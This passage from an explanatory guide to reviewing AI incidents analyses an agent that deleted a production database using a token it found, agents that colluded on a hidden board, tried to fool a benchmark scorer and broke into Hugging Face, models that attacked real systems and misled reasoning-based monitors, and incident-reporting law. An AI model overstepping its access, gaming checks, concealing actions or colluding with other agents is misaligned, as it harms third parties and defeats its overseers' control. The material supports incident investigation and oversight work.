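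Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The agent began its reply with a rule against guessing, in capitals and with a swear word. It said it had broken that rule by guessing that deleting a staging volume (a unit of storage) would affect only staging, the copy of the system that developers use for testing. It quoted another rule, declared "I violated every principle I was given" and listed four failings.

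| Test | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses the question | 1 | It gives one reason, the guess about staging, but spends most of its length on rules and blame |
| Specific | 1 | It mentions the login problem that the agent was trying to fix, but not the digital key it used or where it found the key |
| Supported by the record | 0 | Nothing published outside the reply shows that the agent made this guess |
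| Says what is unknown | 0 | It lists checks that the agent skipped before the deletion, but nothing that it couldn't know afterwards |
| Holds under follow-up | Not tested | Crane's post reports no further questions |

The confession is also wrong about at least one rule, going by the agent's own quotation. That rule forbids destructive git commands unless the user asks for them. Git is a program that tracks changes to code, but the agent deleted the volume by sending a request to Railway. In its reply, the agent says that deleting a volume is far worse than the examples in the rule, which is true, but the deletion still wasn't a git command. The rule against guessing fits better, if the agent did guess.

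Crane took the confession as proof that the agent had ignored its safety rules. But from the published wording, it is quite possible that nobody had written a rule about deleting storage through Railway, although the full set of rules isn't public and another rule may have covered the case. A company that believes the confession might reword its existing rules more forcefully. If it checked the quotation, it would see that it needs a new rule, or preferably a key that can't delete anything.

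The question itself may have invited contrition. Crane, posting as jeremyccrane, also discussed the case on the programmers' forum Hacker News, in *An AI agent deleted our production database. The agent's confession is below*. One commenter there observed that people who ask each other "Why did you do that?" usually want reassurance rather than information. Another thought that asking a model could still help to identify what in its instructions had triggered the action. That is a fair use of the reply, whose guess about staging is a good lead. A reviewer could follow it up by asking which line in the transcript identified the volume as a staging volume.

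### The five questions applied to the deletion

The main sources for answering "What happened?", besides Crane's post, are a statement by Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* and an ABC News report by Leib (2026), *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

| Date | Event | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April | The agent meets a login problem while working in staging | Reported by Crane only |
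| 24 April | It finds a Railway token, a digital key, in a file unrelated to its task | Crane; Railway confirms that it found a token on the user's machine |
| 24 April | It sends one request, and Railway's system deletes the production volume | Crane and Railway both published the command |
| 25 April | Rental businesses have no records for customers arriving to collect cars | Reported by Crane |
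| 26 or 27 April | Railway restores the data | Crane and Railway agree; reports of Crane's announcement differ on the date |
| By 28 April | Railway makes deletions through this route reversible for 48 hours | Reported by Railway |
| Unknown | The agent forms the plan to delete a volume | No transcript is public |

Crane's post, written before the recovery, says that the backups went with the volume and that three months of reservations were gone. Railway later explained that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable on screen, and that the company also kept disaster backups elsewhere. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full". The AI Incident Database's entry under *Cursor* includes the recovery, but a reviewer who relied on Crane's post alone would have recorded a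 permanent loss. News reports also need checking, since Leib calls Cursor "Railway's AI code editor" although the two companies are separate.

The answer to "Why?" is unknown. Two possible explanations are the agent's guess about staging and a tendency in the model to push past obstacles. Anthropic had already reported some increase in "overly agentic behavior in computer-use settings" when it assessed Opus 4.6. According to NDTV, Anthropic had also seen the model aggressively acquire authentication tokens during internal use. This resembles what happened at PocketOS, but it doesn't show that the same tendency was the cause. To test that, someone would have to rebuild the staging task with a dummy volume and count how often the agent goes looking for a key.

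"Who is responsible?" has a partial answer. PocketOS contributed by keeping a powerful token where the agent could read it, and Railway by carrying out the deletion immediately. Abdelwahab writes that "the token was provisioned with account scoped access", but doesn't say who chose that access. Crane says that he created the token and that Railway didn't warn him what it could do. Abdelwahab concedes that the process didn't make the right choice obvious.

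The contracts aren't public, so the legal duties are unknown. PocketOS has to answer to the rental businesses, and its suppliers have to answer to PocketOS. Railway answered publicly. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic, and Anthropic had not yet replied to Live Science when it published *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

Blaming Crane alone, as many commenters on Hacker News did, seems too harsh, because Railway's dashboard already had the 48-hour delay that its programming interface lacked. The commenters mainly objected that Crane had given an agent access to such a key and had no recent backup outside Railway. Each company could have closed a route that led to the deletion. The published facts don't show whether Cursor's safeguards failed or whether PocketOS had switched them off.

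Four assumptions answer most of "What was assumed?":

- The agent acted as if deleting the volume would affect only staging. The model asserted this afterwards, and nobody has confirmed it.
- Crane assumed that the token could only add and remove web addresses. He says that PocketOS would never have stored it otherwise.
- Crane also trusted Railway's backups to survive. Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups, as he later pointed out himself.
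- Railway's system treated any request with a valid token as intentional. Abdelwahab explains that automated scripts had long relied on this, and that agents are now stretching the assumptions behind it.

Crane told ABC News that "I thought we were protected", which covers the middle two fairly well.

The 48-hour delay is the strongest candidate for an answer to "What could have differed?" With it, PocketOS could have undone the deletion within minutes, though the delay wouldn't have stopped the agent from sending the request. A recent backup with another provider would also have shortened the disruption.

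A narrower token might not have prevented the deletion. Crane says Railway's tokens can't be restricted at all, while Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to one workspace, one project or one environment, such as staging. But this token existed to manage the web addresses of PocketOS's services, so it may have needed access to production. Abdelwahab doesn't describe a project token that can only change addresses. Unless Railway offered one, a token limited to production could perhaps have deleted the same volume.

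Crane also wanted Railway to ask for confirmation, for example by making the user type DELETE. Commenters pointed out that an agent could send the word too. Crane's post had already addressed this by proposing a confirmation that an agent can't complete, such as a text message to a person.

The most important unknown is whether a person approved the command in Cursor. A reply in *Critical incident*, a forum thread about a different deletion, explains that the agent asks before running a command if Auto-Run is off. According to the same thread, Cursor's protection for external files doesn't apply to terminal commands, and the request to Railway was a terminal command. Crane's account doesn't give the Auto-Run setting. When another user reported losing data, the reply in *Production Data Loss Incident Caused by Cursor Agent Shell Command* asked for that setting, the exact command and the conversation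 ID. Of these, PocketOS has published only the command.

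## A large audit: the independent investigation of the Hugging Face incident

The investigators of the Hugging Face incident had about 1,300 transcripts, most far too long for a person to read, whereas a reviewer of the PocketOS deletion has one command and no transcript. The investigators also worked inside the company they were investigating, on questions it had agreed to.

### What the agents did

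In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string called a flag. Tens of thousands of agents ran in parallel, and OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another. But roughly 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages in a shared software store. Wijk and colleagues counted more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board between 8 and 13 July.

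Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could solve in the permitted way. They worked together on ways to fool the scoring program, and some thought Hugging Face might have clues about that program. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the open internet. The attack escalated the next day, and about 700 agents eventually joined it. Many agents suddenly stopped running early on 12 July, probably because an outside process ended them, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

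OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible for the incident. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call it the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models breaking into an uninvolved organisation's systems from start to finish on their own.

In July, The Decoder reported the first public explanation, which was that the agents wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions. Wijk and colleagues read the agents' reasoning and concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Many already knew how to produce their flags and were looking for a way to make them seem honestly earned. The motive affects which fix would work, because locking up the answers would do little to stop an agent that is trying to deceive the grader.

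### Seven questions agreed with OpenAI

On 28 July METR published a general proposal, *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. A day later, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation, agreed with OpenAI on an investigation limited to seven questions. The table briefly answers each one and shows how it relates to the five questions in this reference.

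| Agreed question | Short answer | Which of the five it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Which models took part, and did OpenAI intend to release them? | About 95% of the agents ran an unreleased research model and about 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a public one | What happened? |
| What prompts and instructions did the agents receive? | ExploitGym tasks that allowed only one method; later, requests from other agents | What happened? Why? |
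| What key actions did they take, and in what order? | They set up the board, worked on ways to cheat, then attacked Hugging Face | What happened? |
| How did they reason, and how did this change? | They recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but thought it would help their "peers" | Why? What was assumed? |
| Did they take active steps to conceal their actions? | Yes, to fool an automated scorer rather than people, in the cases the investigators saw | What happened? Why? |
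| Did different copies of the models collaborate? | Yes, on a large scale | What happened? |
| Did the benchmark contribute? | Yes; an estimated 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way | Why? What could have differed? |

The first six questions have close equivalents in METR's proposal, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. That is a fair question, since an agent with an impossible task has a reason to look for a way around it. But a benchmark is easier to replace than a training process, so a company might well prefer to blame the benchmark. That explanation is also incomplete, because OpenAI has said that agents were using unsanctioned message boards in training from May onwards, before the ExploitGym runs in July.

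None of the seven questions is about who is responsible. The agreement also excluded how well the safeguards worked, how far the break-in extended, and how good OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were. Three subjects from METR's proposal were missing too: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training produced the behaviour.

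The gap about training is the most frustrating because there was a good lead. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted assignments from strangers on a message board. Following this lead was outside the investigation's scope, and OpenAI redacted some of the context about how it had trained and used the unreleased model.

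The agreed questions also covered only half of "What was assumed?" The agents had read the ExploitGym paper and assumed that the scorer would check their transcripts for cheating. The investigators understand that it didn't, so an agent could have submitted the flag it had worked out and received full marks. Had the agents known this, they might have had no reason to go near Hugging Face, and OpenAI would instead have had falsely high scores, a less noticeable problem. Someone could test this by running the same agents with a correct description of the scorer, but the investigators had no access to the main model.

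People at OpenAI also made assumptions. Heavy traffic from agents caused an outage of the software store on 4 July, and staff began a security investigation the next day. They switched to a fresh copy of the store on 6 July and approved a restart of the experiments on 7 July. Restarting was the right decision only if the fresh copy had solved the problem, but agents were exchanging messages again within about a day. The independent investigators couldn't pursue who had believed the repair was enough, or on what evidence. The switch also erased the messages on an earlier board, which destroyed evidence unless someone had copied them first.

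### The proposal and what the investigators got

METR had asked for much more than it received. The proposal's requirements in this table come from The Decoder's account of it.

| | METR's proposal | The investigation at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Could run GPT-5.6 Sol but not the main model |
| Transcripts | Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, most with small gaps |
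| Staff | Interviews | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Training data | Search it with a model to see how often similar incidents occurred; ideally, retrain without parts of it | Neither |
| Time | Weeks or months | Six days on site |

METR had allowed for narrower first investigations that would publish basic facts sooner. The work at OpenAI, published on 26 August, four weeks after the agreement, is best judged as one of those. By that standard, it answered "What happened?" well and gave a useful partial answer to "Why?"

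Access to the main model would have helped the investigators most, but OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Without it, the investigators couldn't rerun the agents in the same situation and change one condition at a time. They had to infer causes from what the agents did and wrote, and a chain of thought can leave out the influence that mattered.

### Six days on site

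The three investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, working for METR on contract. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice to look at more data, and each visit led to substantial revisions. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for records, and OpenAI supplied more on several occasions.

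For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. These were useful for reconstructing the attack, but not for estimating what share of agents took part, because attackers were overrepresented. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied a better sample of 1,196 transcripts from agents that had come into contact with the message board, 1,074 from the unreleased model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. This set overlapped with the earlier one, and together they contained about 1,300 transcripts.

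With the larger set, the investigators could measure participation. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack took off joined in quickly. The overall rate is below 60% (700 out of 1,200) because that total includes agents from the whole period. A reviewer should find out how a company selected its records before calculating any percentage from them.

The other main source was a copy of the board. The relevant part of the software store contained about 20 million files and directories, roughly 1.2 million of which began with a prefix that the agents used to mark their messages. Most of these were fragments of larger files that the agents had split up to send. The investigators identified about 6,000 files and 63,000 ordinary messages. With help from an OpenAI researcher, they also examined the remaining 18.8 million entries and found nothing that looked like deliberate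 communication.

The investigators traced the messages agents sent one another on the board to the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read them, where they could see the reasoning before and after each message. For example, they picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with a single coordinating agent. The sample gives only a rough estimate (the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%), but it is enough to show that this agent's influence went well beyond the few it dealt with directly.

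### Checking for missing records

To find out how much they were missing, the investigators drew a random sample of 100 ordinary messages sent between 7 and 13 July and searched their transcripts for the action that produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. But many of those agents' transcripts had gaps, so the collection contained only a bit over 90% of that activity.

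This test takes little effort, and other reviewers should copy it. It works because the two sources came from different systems. A message without an author can show that a transcript is missing, which reviewers couldn't learn from the other transcripts alone.

Even if the investigators had found an author for all 100 messages, agents outside the collection could still have written about 3% of the total, since a sample of 100 would include none of those messages about one time in twenty. The sample also came only from the board, so it couldn't include messages that agents sent elsewhere. OpenAI estimated that this board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication that passed through the software store. The investigators found that plausible but didn't check it carefully. They also saw agents passing files through outside services, though apparently not many.

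Coverage of 90% is good enough to describe what most agents did, but much weaker for rare behaviour. If only one agent tried to warn a person, its transcript could be among those missing. The version of the report on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, describes an agent that recognised the attack as malicious and decided not to take part. The records are too incomplete to establish exactly how many others did the same.

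Several gaps came from the way the system ran. When a container (the isolated environment an agent worked in) was reset, recent activity could vanish from the transcript, and some transcripts seem to end early. The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times, so the investigators had to reconstruct when each action happened. Agents had also altered some records, and the investigators couldn't rule out changes they had missed.

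### AI models as analysts

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Three people couldn't have read them in six days, so the investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed large teams of further agents. The agents looked for patterns and picked out short passages for a person to inspect. The work used about $400,000 of free model credits from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript.

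The analysts produced well over a thousand pages of reports, which were often hard to follow and failed to highlight the most important findings. The analysts also made errors and poor judgements that the investigators didn't notice for some time. Checking by hand was slow, because a line from the message board or a chain of thought meant little without a lot of surrounding context, so the investigators had to accept much of what the analysts told them. The investigators expect some mistakes remain.

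GPT-5.6 Sol also often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The investigators worry that this made the agents' reasoning and deception look more innocent, or their teamwork more impressive, than they were. For example, if an agent wrote that it was helping its peers, an analyst might report helpfulness as the motive without considering others. This affects answers to "Why?" far more than answers to "What happened?", which server logs can help to settle.

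GPT-5.6 Sol, which the investigators used as an assistant, had also taken part in the incident. About one in twenty of the agents involved ran on it. The investigators didn't catch it lying, but they aren't confident that they would have. One investigator wrote, in a post archived by The Code, that there was no strong reason to expect the analysts to sabotage the work, but that investigations of this kind look likely to get harder.

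The investigators had good reason to use AI analysts. They estimate that a capable person with enough time would have made fewer errors, but nobody could have read this much material in the time available. Better prompts also helped somewhat. Still, it makes sense to trust some findings more than others. The count of messages on the board is reliable because it comes from a program that sorted them by fixed patterns, and anyone with the data could run it again. The message-tracing test is nearly as reliable. An account of why one agent changed its plans is "inferred" at best, because a model selected and summarised it and no person read it in full.

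A later reviewer could also estimate the analysts' error rate. Suppose the analysts submit 500 findings, and a person checks 50 chosen at random against the full transcripts. If five are wrong, the error rate is probably between about 3% and 22%. The reviewer can then tell readers how much to rely on the other 450. A second model could do some of this checking, preferably one from another developer that had no part in the incident. However, two models can still agree on an unsupported answer.

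### Who controlled the scope and the text

OpenAI set the period under investigation, agreed to the list of questions and could redact any non-public information. It also commented on drafts, and in response the investigators corrected errors and changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. In return, they could describe the general scope and terms of their work, and could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important that they were not allowed to mention. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important apart from the redactions noted in the text. METR took no payment.

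Readers objected to these terms. One commenter on the LessWrong version blamed OpenAI for "demanding these extremely restrictive terms for access" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted a neutral body with editorial independence and the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American air crashes, and suggested that if companies won't agree to that, the law should require it after sufficiently severe incidents.

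The investigators defend the arrangement in their report. They think bringing in outsiders early is very valuable, and they call the exercise "an excellent precedent" for investigating such incidents. They point out that OpenAI gave them over a thousand unredacted transcripts while its own inquiry was still under way, and that staff answered questions during an unusually busy period. They also published the list of excluded topics, which made some of the criticism possible.

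Both sides have a point, but the critics are right about the scope. Readers can tell that something was redacted if the investigators may mention it, whereas a report still looks complete when nobody was allowed to ask certain questions. The excluded questions, such as why safeguards failed and whether the planned repairs would work, were the ones that could have embarrassed OpenAI's managers. An investigation confined to the agents' behaviour also does little to satisfy people who want the company's decisions examined first, or to settle the allegations in California's lawsuit.

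OpenAI's own report, *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, says that the company investigated why its safeguards had failed, and that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, validated key findings. But OpenAI engaged those advisers, and METR and Redwood didn't see the report before it came out or check its claims. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives its length as 37 pages, against 91 for the independent report. The difference in evidence matters more than the difference in length. According to a commentary on LessWrong, *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, the company's report contains "essentially no verbatim model reasoning", while the investigators quoted the agents at length. Readers can use those quotations to dispute the investigators' interpretations.

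Cotra, one of the three investigators, has since made a broader argument for publishing evidence in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra worries that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies. An auditor of financial accounts can compare the figures with an agreed standard, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might undermine human control, and companies don't make standardised safety claims that are straightforward to check. An auditor's approval of an AI company is therefore mostly a judgement, and other people need the evidence to decide whether they share it.

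Outsiders have since examined one of the excluded subjects, OpenAI's internal system for monitoring agents. In October, one employee each from METR and Redwood spent three weeks trying to defeat it, and METR reports that they found a number of new vulnerabilities. The test provides evidence about the monitoring in October, but doesn't show whether the monitoring should have caught the agents in July.

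### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR has since agreed to investigate the misconfigured security tests at Anthropic, which led to four incidents in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems. In each, the prompt had told the model it had no internet access. Anthropic says the agreement gives METR wide access, including to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and allows employees to share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks but can be extended, and Anthropic intends to give METR as much time as it considers necessary. These terms are much closer to METR's proposal than OpenAI's were.

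As of 23 November 2026, METR's list of publications included no report on these incidents. For now, the public has only Anthropic's own account.

The outside investigation led Anthropic to a fourth incident before METR published anything. Anthropic had found the first three in July by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, its staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained the fourth. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

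Anthropic also withdrew its first answer to "Why?" In July it had said that Claude appeared to attack real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation, as the models had repeatedly written in their chains of thought. The company now says it shouldn't have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It showed single tool results from the worst incident to fresh copies of the same model, Claude Mythos 5. The copies were much more likely to recognise a real system than the model had been during the run. Clearer evidence that the system was real didn't meaningfully change what the model did until the evidence became unambiguous. Anthropic concludes that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue, though it found no single cause in training.

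Good behaviour needed the same scrutiny as bad behaviour. The internal research model had stopped when it recognised a real target, but it carried on in most reruns, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

An agent's reasoning can mislead an AI analyst that reads it. Anthropic tested whether new monitors that read chains of thought after the event would have caught the incidents. They would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because they concluded from the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and no real harm was occurring. GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar weakness when it read the transcripts at OpenAI. A reviewer can guard against this by giving one analyst only the agent's actions and their results, then comparing its description with that of an analyst that also saw the reasoning.

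Some critics doubt that METR can hold Anthropic to account, whatever its access. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it can't because it has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Gyges quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to decline the audit. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published a month later, announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. It requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate, but this requirement doesn't cover social ties.

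The objection about authority is the strongest. In Bovens's terms, METR can question Anthropic and judge its conduct, but any consequences depend on what METR can publish and who acts on it. METR's other recent work at Anthropic suggests that better access can lead to a less informative publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but removed nothing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators had far more access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

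Two cases don't establish a pattern, but there is reason to expect one, because an evaluator who sees more will see more that the company wants to keep secret. In November, METR partly addressed this problem by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. A report on the four incidents will need something similar if the evidence about their causes is in Anthropic's training data.

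## Reporting the findings and following them up

The clinic's director hasn't read the transcript and has to decide from the reviewer's report what to change. For each question, the report should therefore give a short finding, the evidence for it and the reviewer's confidence in it. Suppose again that the supplier had removed the confirmation step its contract required. The main page might look like this:

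| Question | Finding | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened? | The agent cancelled fourteen appointments, eight of them wrongly | Transcript; calendar company's log | High |
| Why? | It took "away on Tuesday" to mean the whole day | Chain of thought; test runs with and without the hours of the absence | Moderate |
| Who is responsible? | The supplier had the duty to make the agent ask first; the clinic must answer to the patients | Contract; supplier's release history | High |
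| What was assumed? | The manager expected the agent to ask about unclear requests | Interview; a colleague's recollection | Moderate |
| What could have differed? | Showing the hours of the absence would have made the mistake less likely | The same test runs | Moderate; the size of the effect is uncertain |

High confidence here means that independent records agree. Moderate confidence means that the evidence points one way but another explanation could still be true.

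The report should then cover disagreements and unknowns. If the supplier insists that the manager's wording was the real cause, the report should quote that objection, followed by the reviewer's reply. For each unknown, it should name the missing evidence, such as Monday's permission settings. If anyone had the right to redact the text, the report should disclose that at the top.

Each corrective action needs an owner, a date and a test of success:

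| Action | Owner | Date | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the hours of each absence to the calendar's reply | A named engineer at the supplier | 15 June | No wrong cancellation in 60 test runs of Monday's request |
| Hold text messages until someone has approved the list | Practice manager | 15 June | The manager rejects a wrong list planted among ordinary ones |
| Save the permission settings with every run | A named engineer at the supplier | 30 June | For ten runs picked at random, a reviewer can establish what the agent could read |

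The test matters most, because people can finish a repair that doesn't work, as OpenAI's staff did when they replaced the software store in July. Sixty clean runs would be fairly good evidence that the clinic's agent now makes the mistake less than 5% of the time. Someone other than the owner should run the test, and a failure should reopen the review. "Remind staff to write clearer requests" belongs in the table only if someone can propose a way to tell whether it worked.

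### Reviews without blame and reviews with sanctions

The supplier's product manager knows why the confirmation step disappeared, but may not explain it if someone could lose their job as a result. Reviews that assign no blame are meant to remove that fear.

Aviation has the best-known example. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no national system for warning other airlines' pilots. The United States set one up in 1976. Reports go to NASA, which cannot punish pilots and removes the names. The Federal Aviation Administration can punish pilots, but it generally waives the penalty for those who report a violation within ten days, if the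 violation was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident.

Such protection can greatly increase the number of reports. Denmark's air traffic controllers filed about 15 a year until a 2001 law protected those who reported honest mistakes. The next year they filed more than 900. The increase shows that controllers had been keeping quiet, but doesn't by itself show that flying became safer. Some software companies follow the same principle. Google's engineers write "blameless" reports on outages, assuming that everyone acted sensibly on what they knew at the time.

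The case for sanctions is strongest where people know the rule, can easily follow it and still don't. In 2009 two American specialists in patient safety, Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost, argued that hospitals had taken the no-blame approach too far. Many doctors still didn't clean their hands reliably, even where hospitals had made it easy. Wachter and Pronovost proposed barring doctors from treating patients for a week if they kept failing to clean their hands after warnings.

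The product manager who went against an engineer's advice and removed a required safeguard looks more like one of those doctors than like the confused pilots. Patients may also reasonably feel that a review which can't criticise anyone protects the clinic rather than them. And a process that could never lead to any consequence isn't accountability by Bovens's definition.

The common solution is to run two proceedings. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates air accidents to prevent future ones, while the aviation regulator deals with pilots' licences and courts deal with compensation. Federal law keeps the Board's own report, which contains its conclusions, out of lawsuits for damages, but the parties can use its investigators' factual reports.

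A clinic can copy most of this. The reviewer should not be the person who decides on discipline, so a small organisation may need to hire a reviewer from outside. Both get the transcript and the logs, but only the reviewer gets the interview notes. The clinic should announce the exceptions beforehand, such as deliberate harm, destroying records or lying to the reviewer. It also shouldn't promise more secrecy than the law allows, because a court may be able to demand the notes.

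The protection should cover individuals but not the company. An engineer can then describe a bad decision without fear of dismissal, and a customer or regulator can still penalise the company for it.

### What companies have said after AI incidents

Companies with no duty to respond rarely give a useful public account. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about harm involving AI, began tagging official responses in 2023. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examines all 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the database on 10 March 2025.

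They first sorted every incident by who was harmed and by whether the system's developer and deployer (here called the operator) were known. They then read the 638 reports on the 48 incidents with a tagged response. Finally, they compared similar incidents with and without a response.

The database defines a response as a public, official statement from a party allegedly responsible for the system. Only 5 of the 163 tagged reports met that definition. Most of the others recorded the reactions of victims, parents or lawmakers, or quoted a company's reply to a journalist or regulator. Those replies often blamed someone else. When *Sports Illustrated* was accused of publishing AI-generated articles under invented authors, its publisher blamed an outside supplier, which had assured it that humans wrote them.

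The official statements included Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release, and a security firm's report on a robot that collided with a 16-month-old boy. The companies promised to learn from the incidents, but didn't explain what they had learned or what they would do differently. An action table like the clinic's would have made those omissions obvious.

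Richards and colleagues found that a known responsible party didn't make a response more likely. Their percentages correspond to roughly these numbers:

| Developer and deployer | Incidents | With a tagged response | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known, and the same organisation | 433 | 16 | 3.7% |
| Different, or only one known | 439 | 18 | 4.1% |
| Neither known | 90 | 14 | 16% |

An unknown party can't issue an official statement, so the tags in the last row record other people's reactions. About 80% of the incidents in that row involved deepfakes, and victims with nobody to complain to often turned to lawmakers. Without that row, the difference almost disappears. The study therefore supports the conclusion that identifying a responsible company isn't enough to get an answer from it, but it doesn't show that known companies answer less often than others.

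The sample also depends on what English-language media reported and what volunteers then submitted. With only five official statements, no comparison between types of company is reliable. Still, the individual cases suggest what makes a company respond. In seven incidents with a tagged response, the same organisation had built and deployed the system, and users were harmed. Authorities used existing trade or data law to hold the organisation to account in three of these incidents, and the response in the other four was mostly insubstantial. When another organisation was harmed, Microsoft opened an official investigation within a month. The researchers found no responses from large technology companies when another business had deployed their language model, which is the clinic's situation.

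### The European Union's reporting duties

The EU AI Act's *Article 73* requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they occurred. According to the definition quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), a serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
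- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the AI system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and at the latest 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Fifteen days may be enough to put together a timeline but not to run a series of tests, so the provider can send an incomplete report and complete it later.

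The provider must also investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has told the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule is useful for any review, because a quick repair can destroy the version that reviewers need to test.

Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it probably binds almost nobody yet. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a copy of the amended timetable, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Under the July regulation, the Act generally won't cover high-risk systems on the market by those dates unless their design later changes significantly.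 I infer from these provisions that Article 73 has little effect before December 2027, but a regulator could read them differently.

The clinic's supplier would probably have nothing to report even after that date, because eight wasted days don't meet the definition. Serious harm to a patient who missed urgent treatment might meet it, if the agent counted as high-risk.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, already have a separate duty to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice provides the detail. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists deadlines of 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Updates are due every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of the incident's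 resolution. Under the code, reports should include the chain of events and an analysis of root causes, including any safeguards that failed. This is closer to a full review than the reporting under the other regimes described here.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 to frontier developers, which train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report four kinds of critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

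- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to evade controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

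Summaries of the law differ on important details. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) says the reporting duty applies to large frontier developers, whereas the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* and Brookings say it applies to frontier developers in general. The statute supports the wider reading. But the Future of Privacy Forum also includes loss of control that causes major property damage. The statute covers loss of control only when it causes death or bodily injury, as Davis Wright Tremaine correctly reports.

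The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to report.

The attack on Hugging Face shows how high the threshold is. Nobody is known to have been injured, so whether OpenAI had to report it under SB 53 probably depends on the fourth category. The agents tried to deceive an automated scorer in a test that wasn't designed to provoke deception. But someone would still have to decide whether the attempt counts as evading the developer's controls, and whether it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

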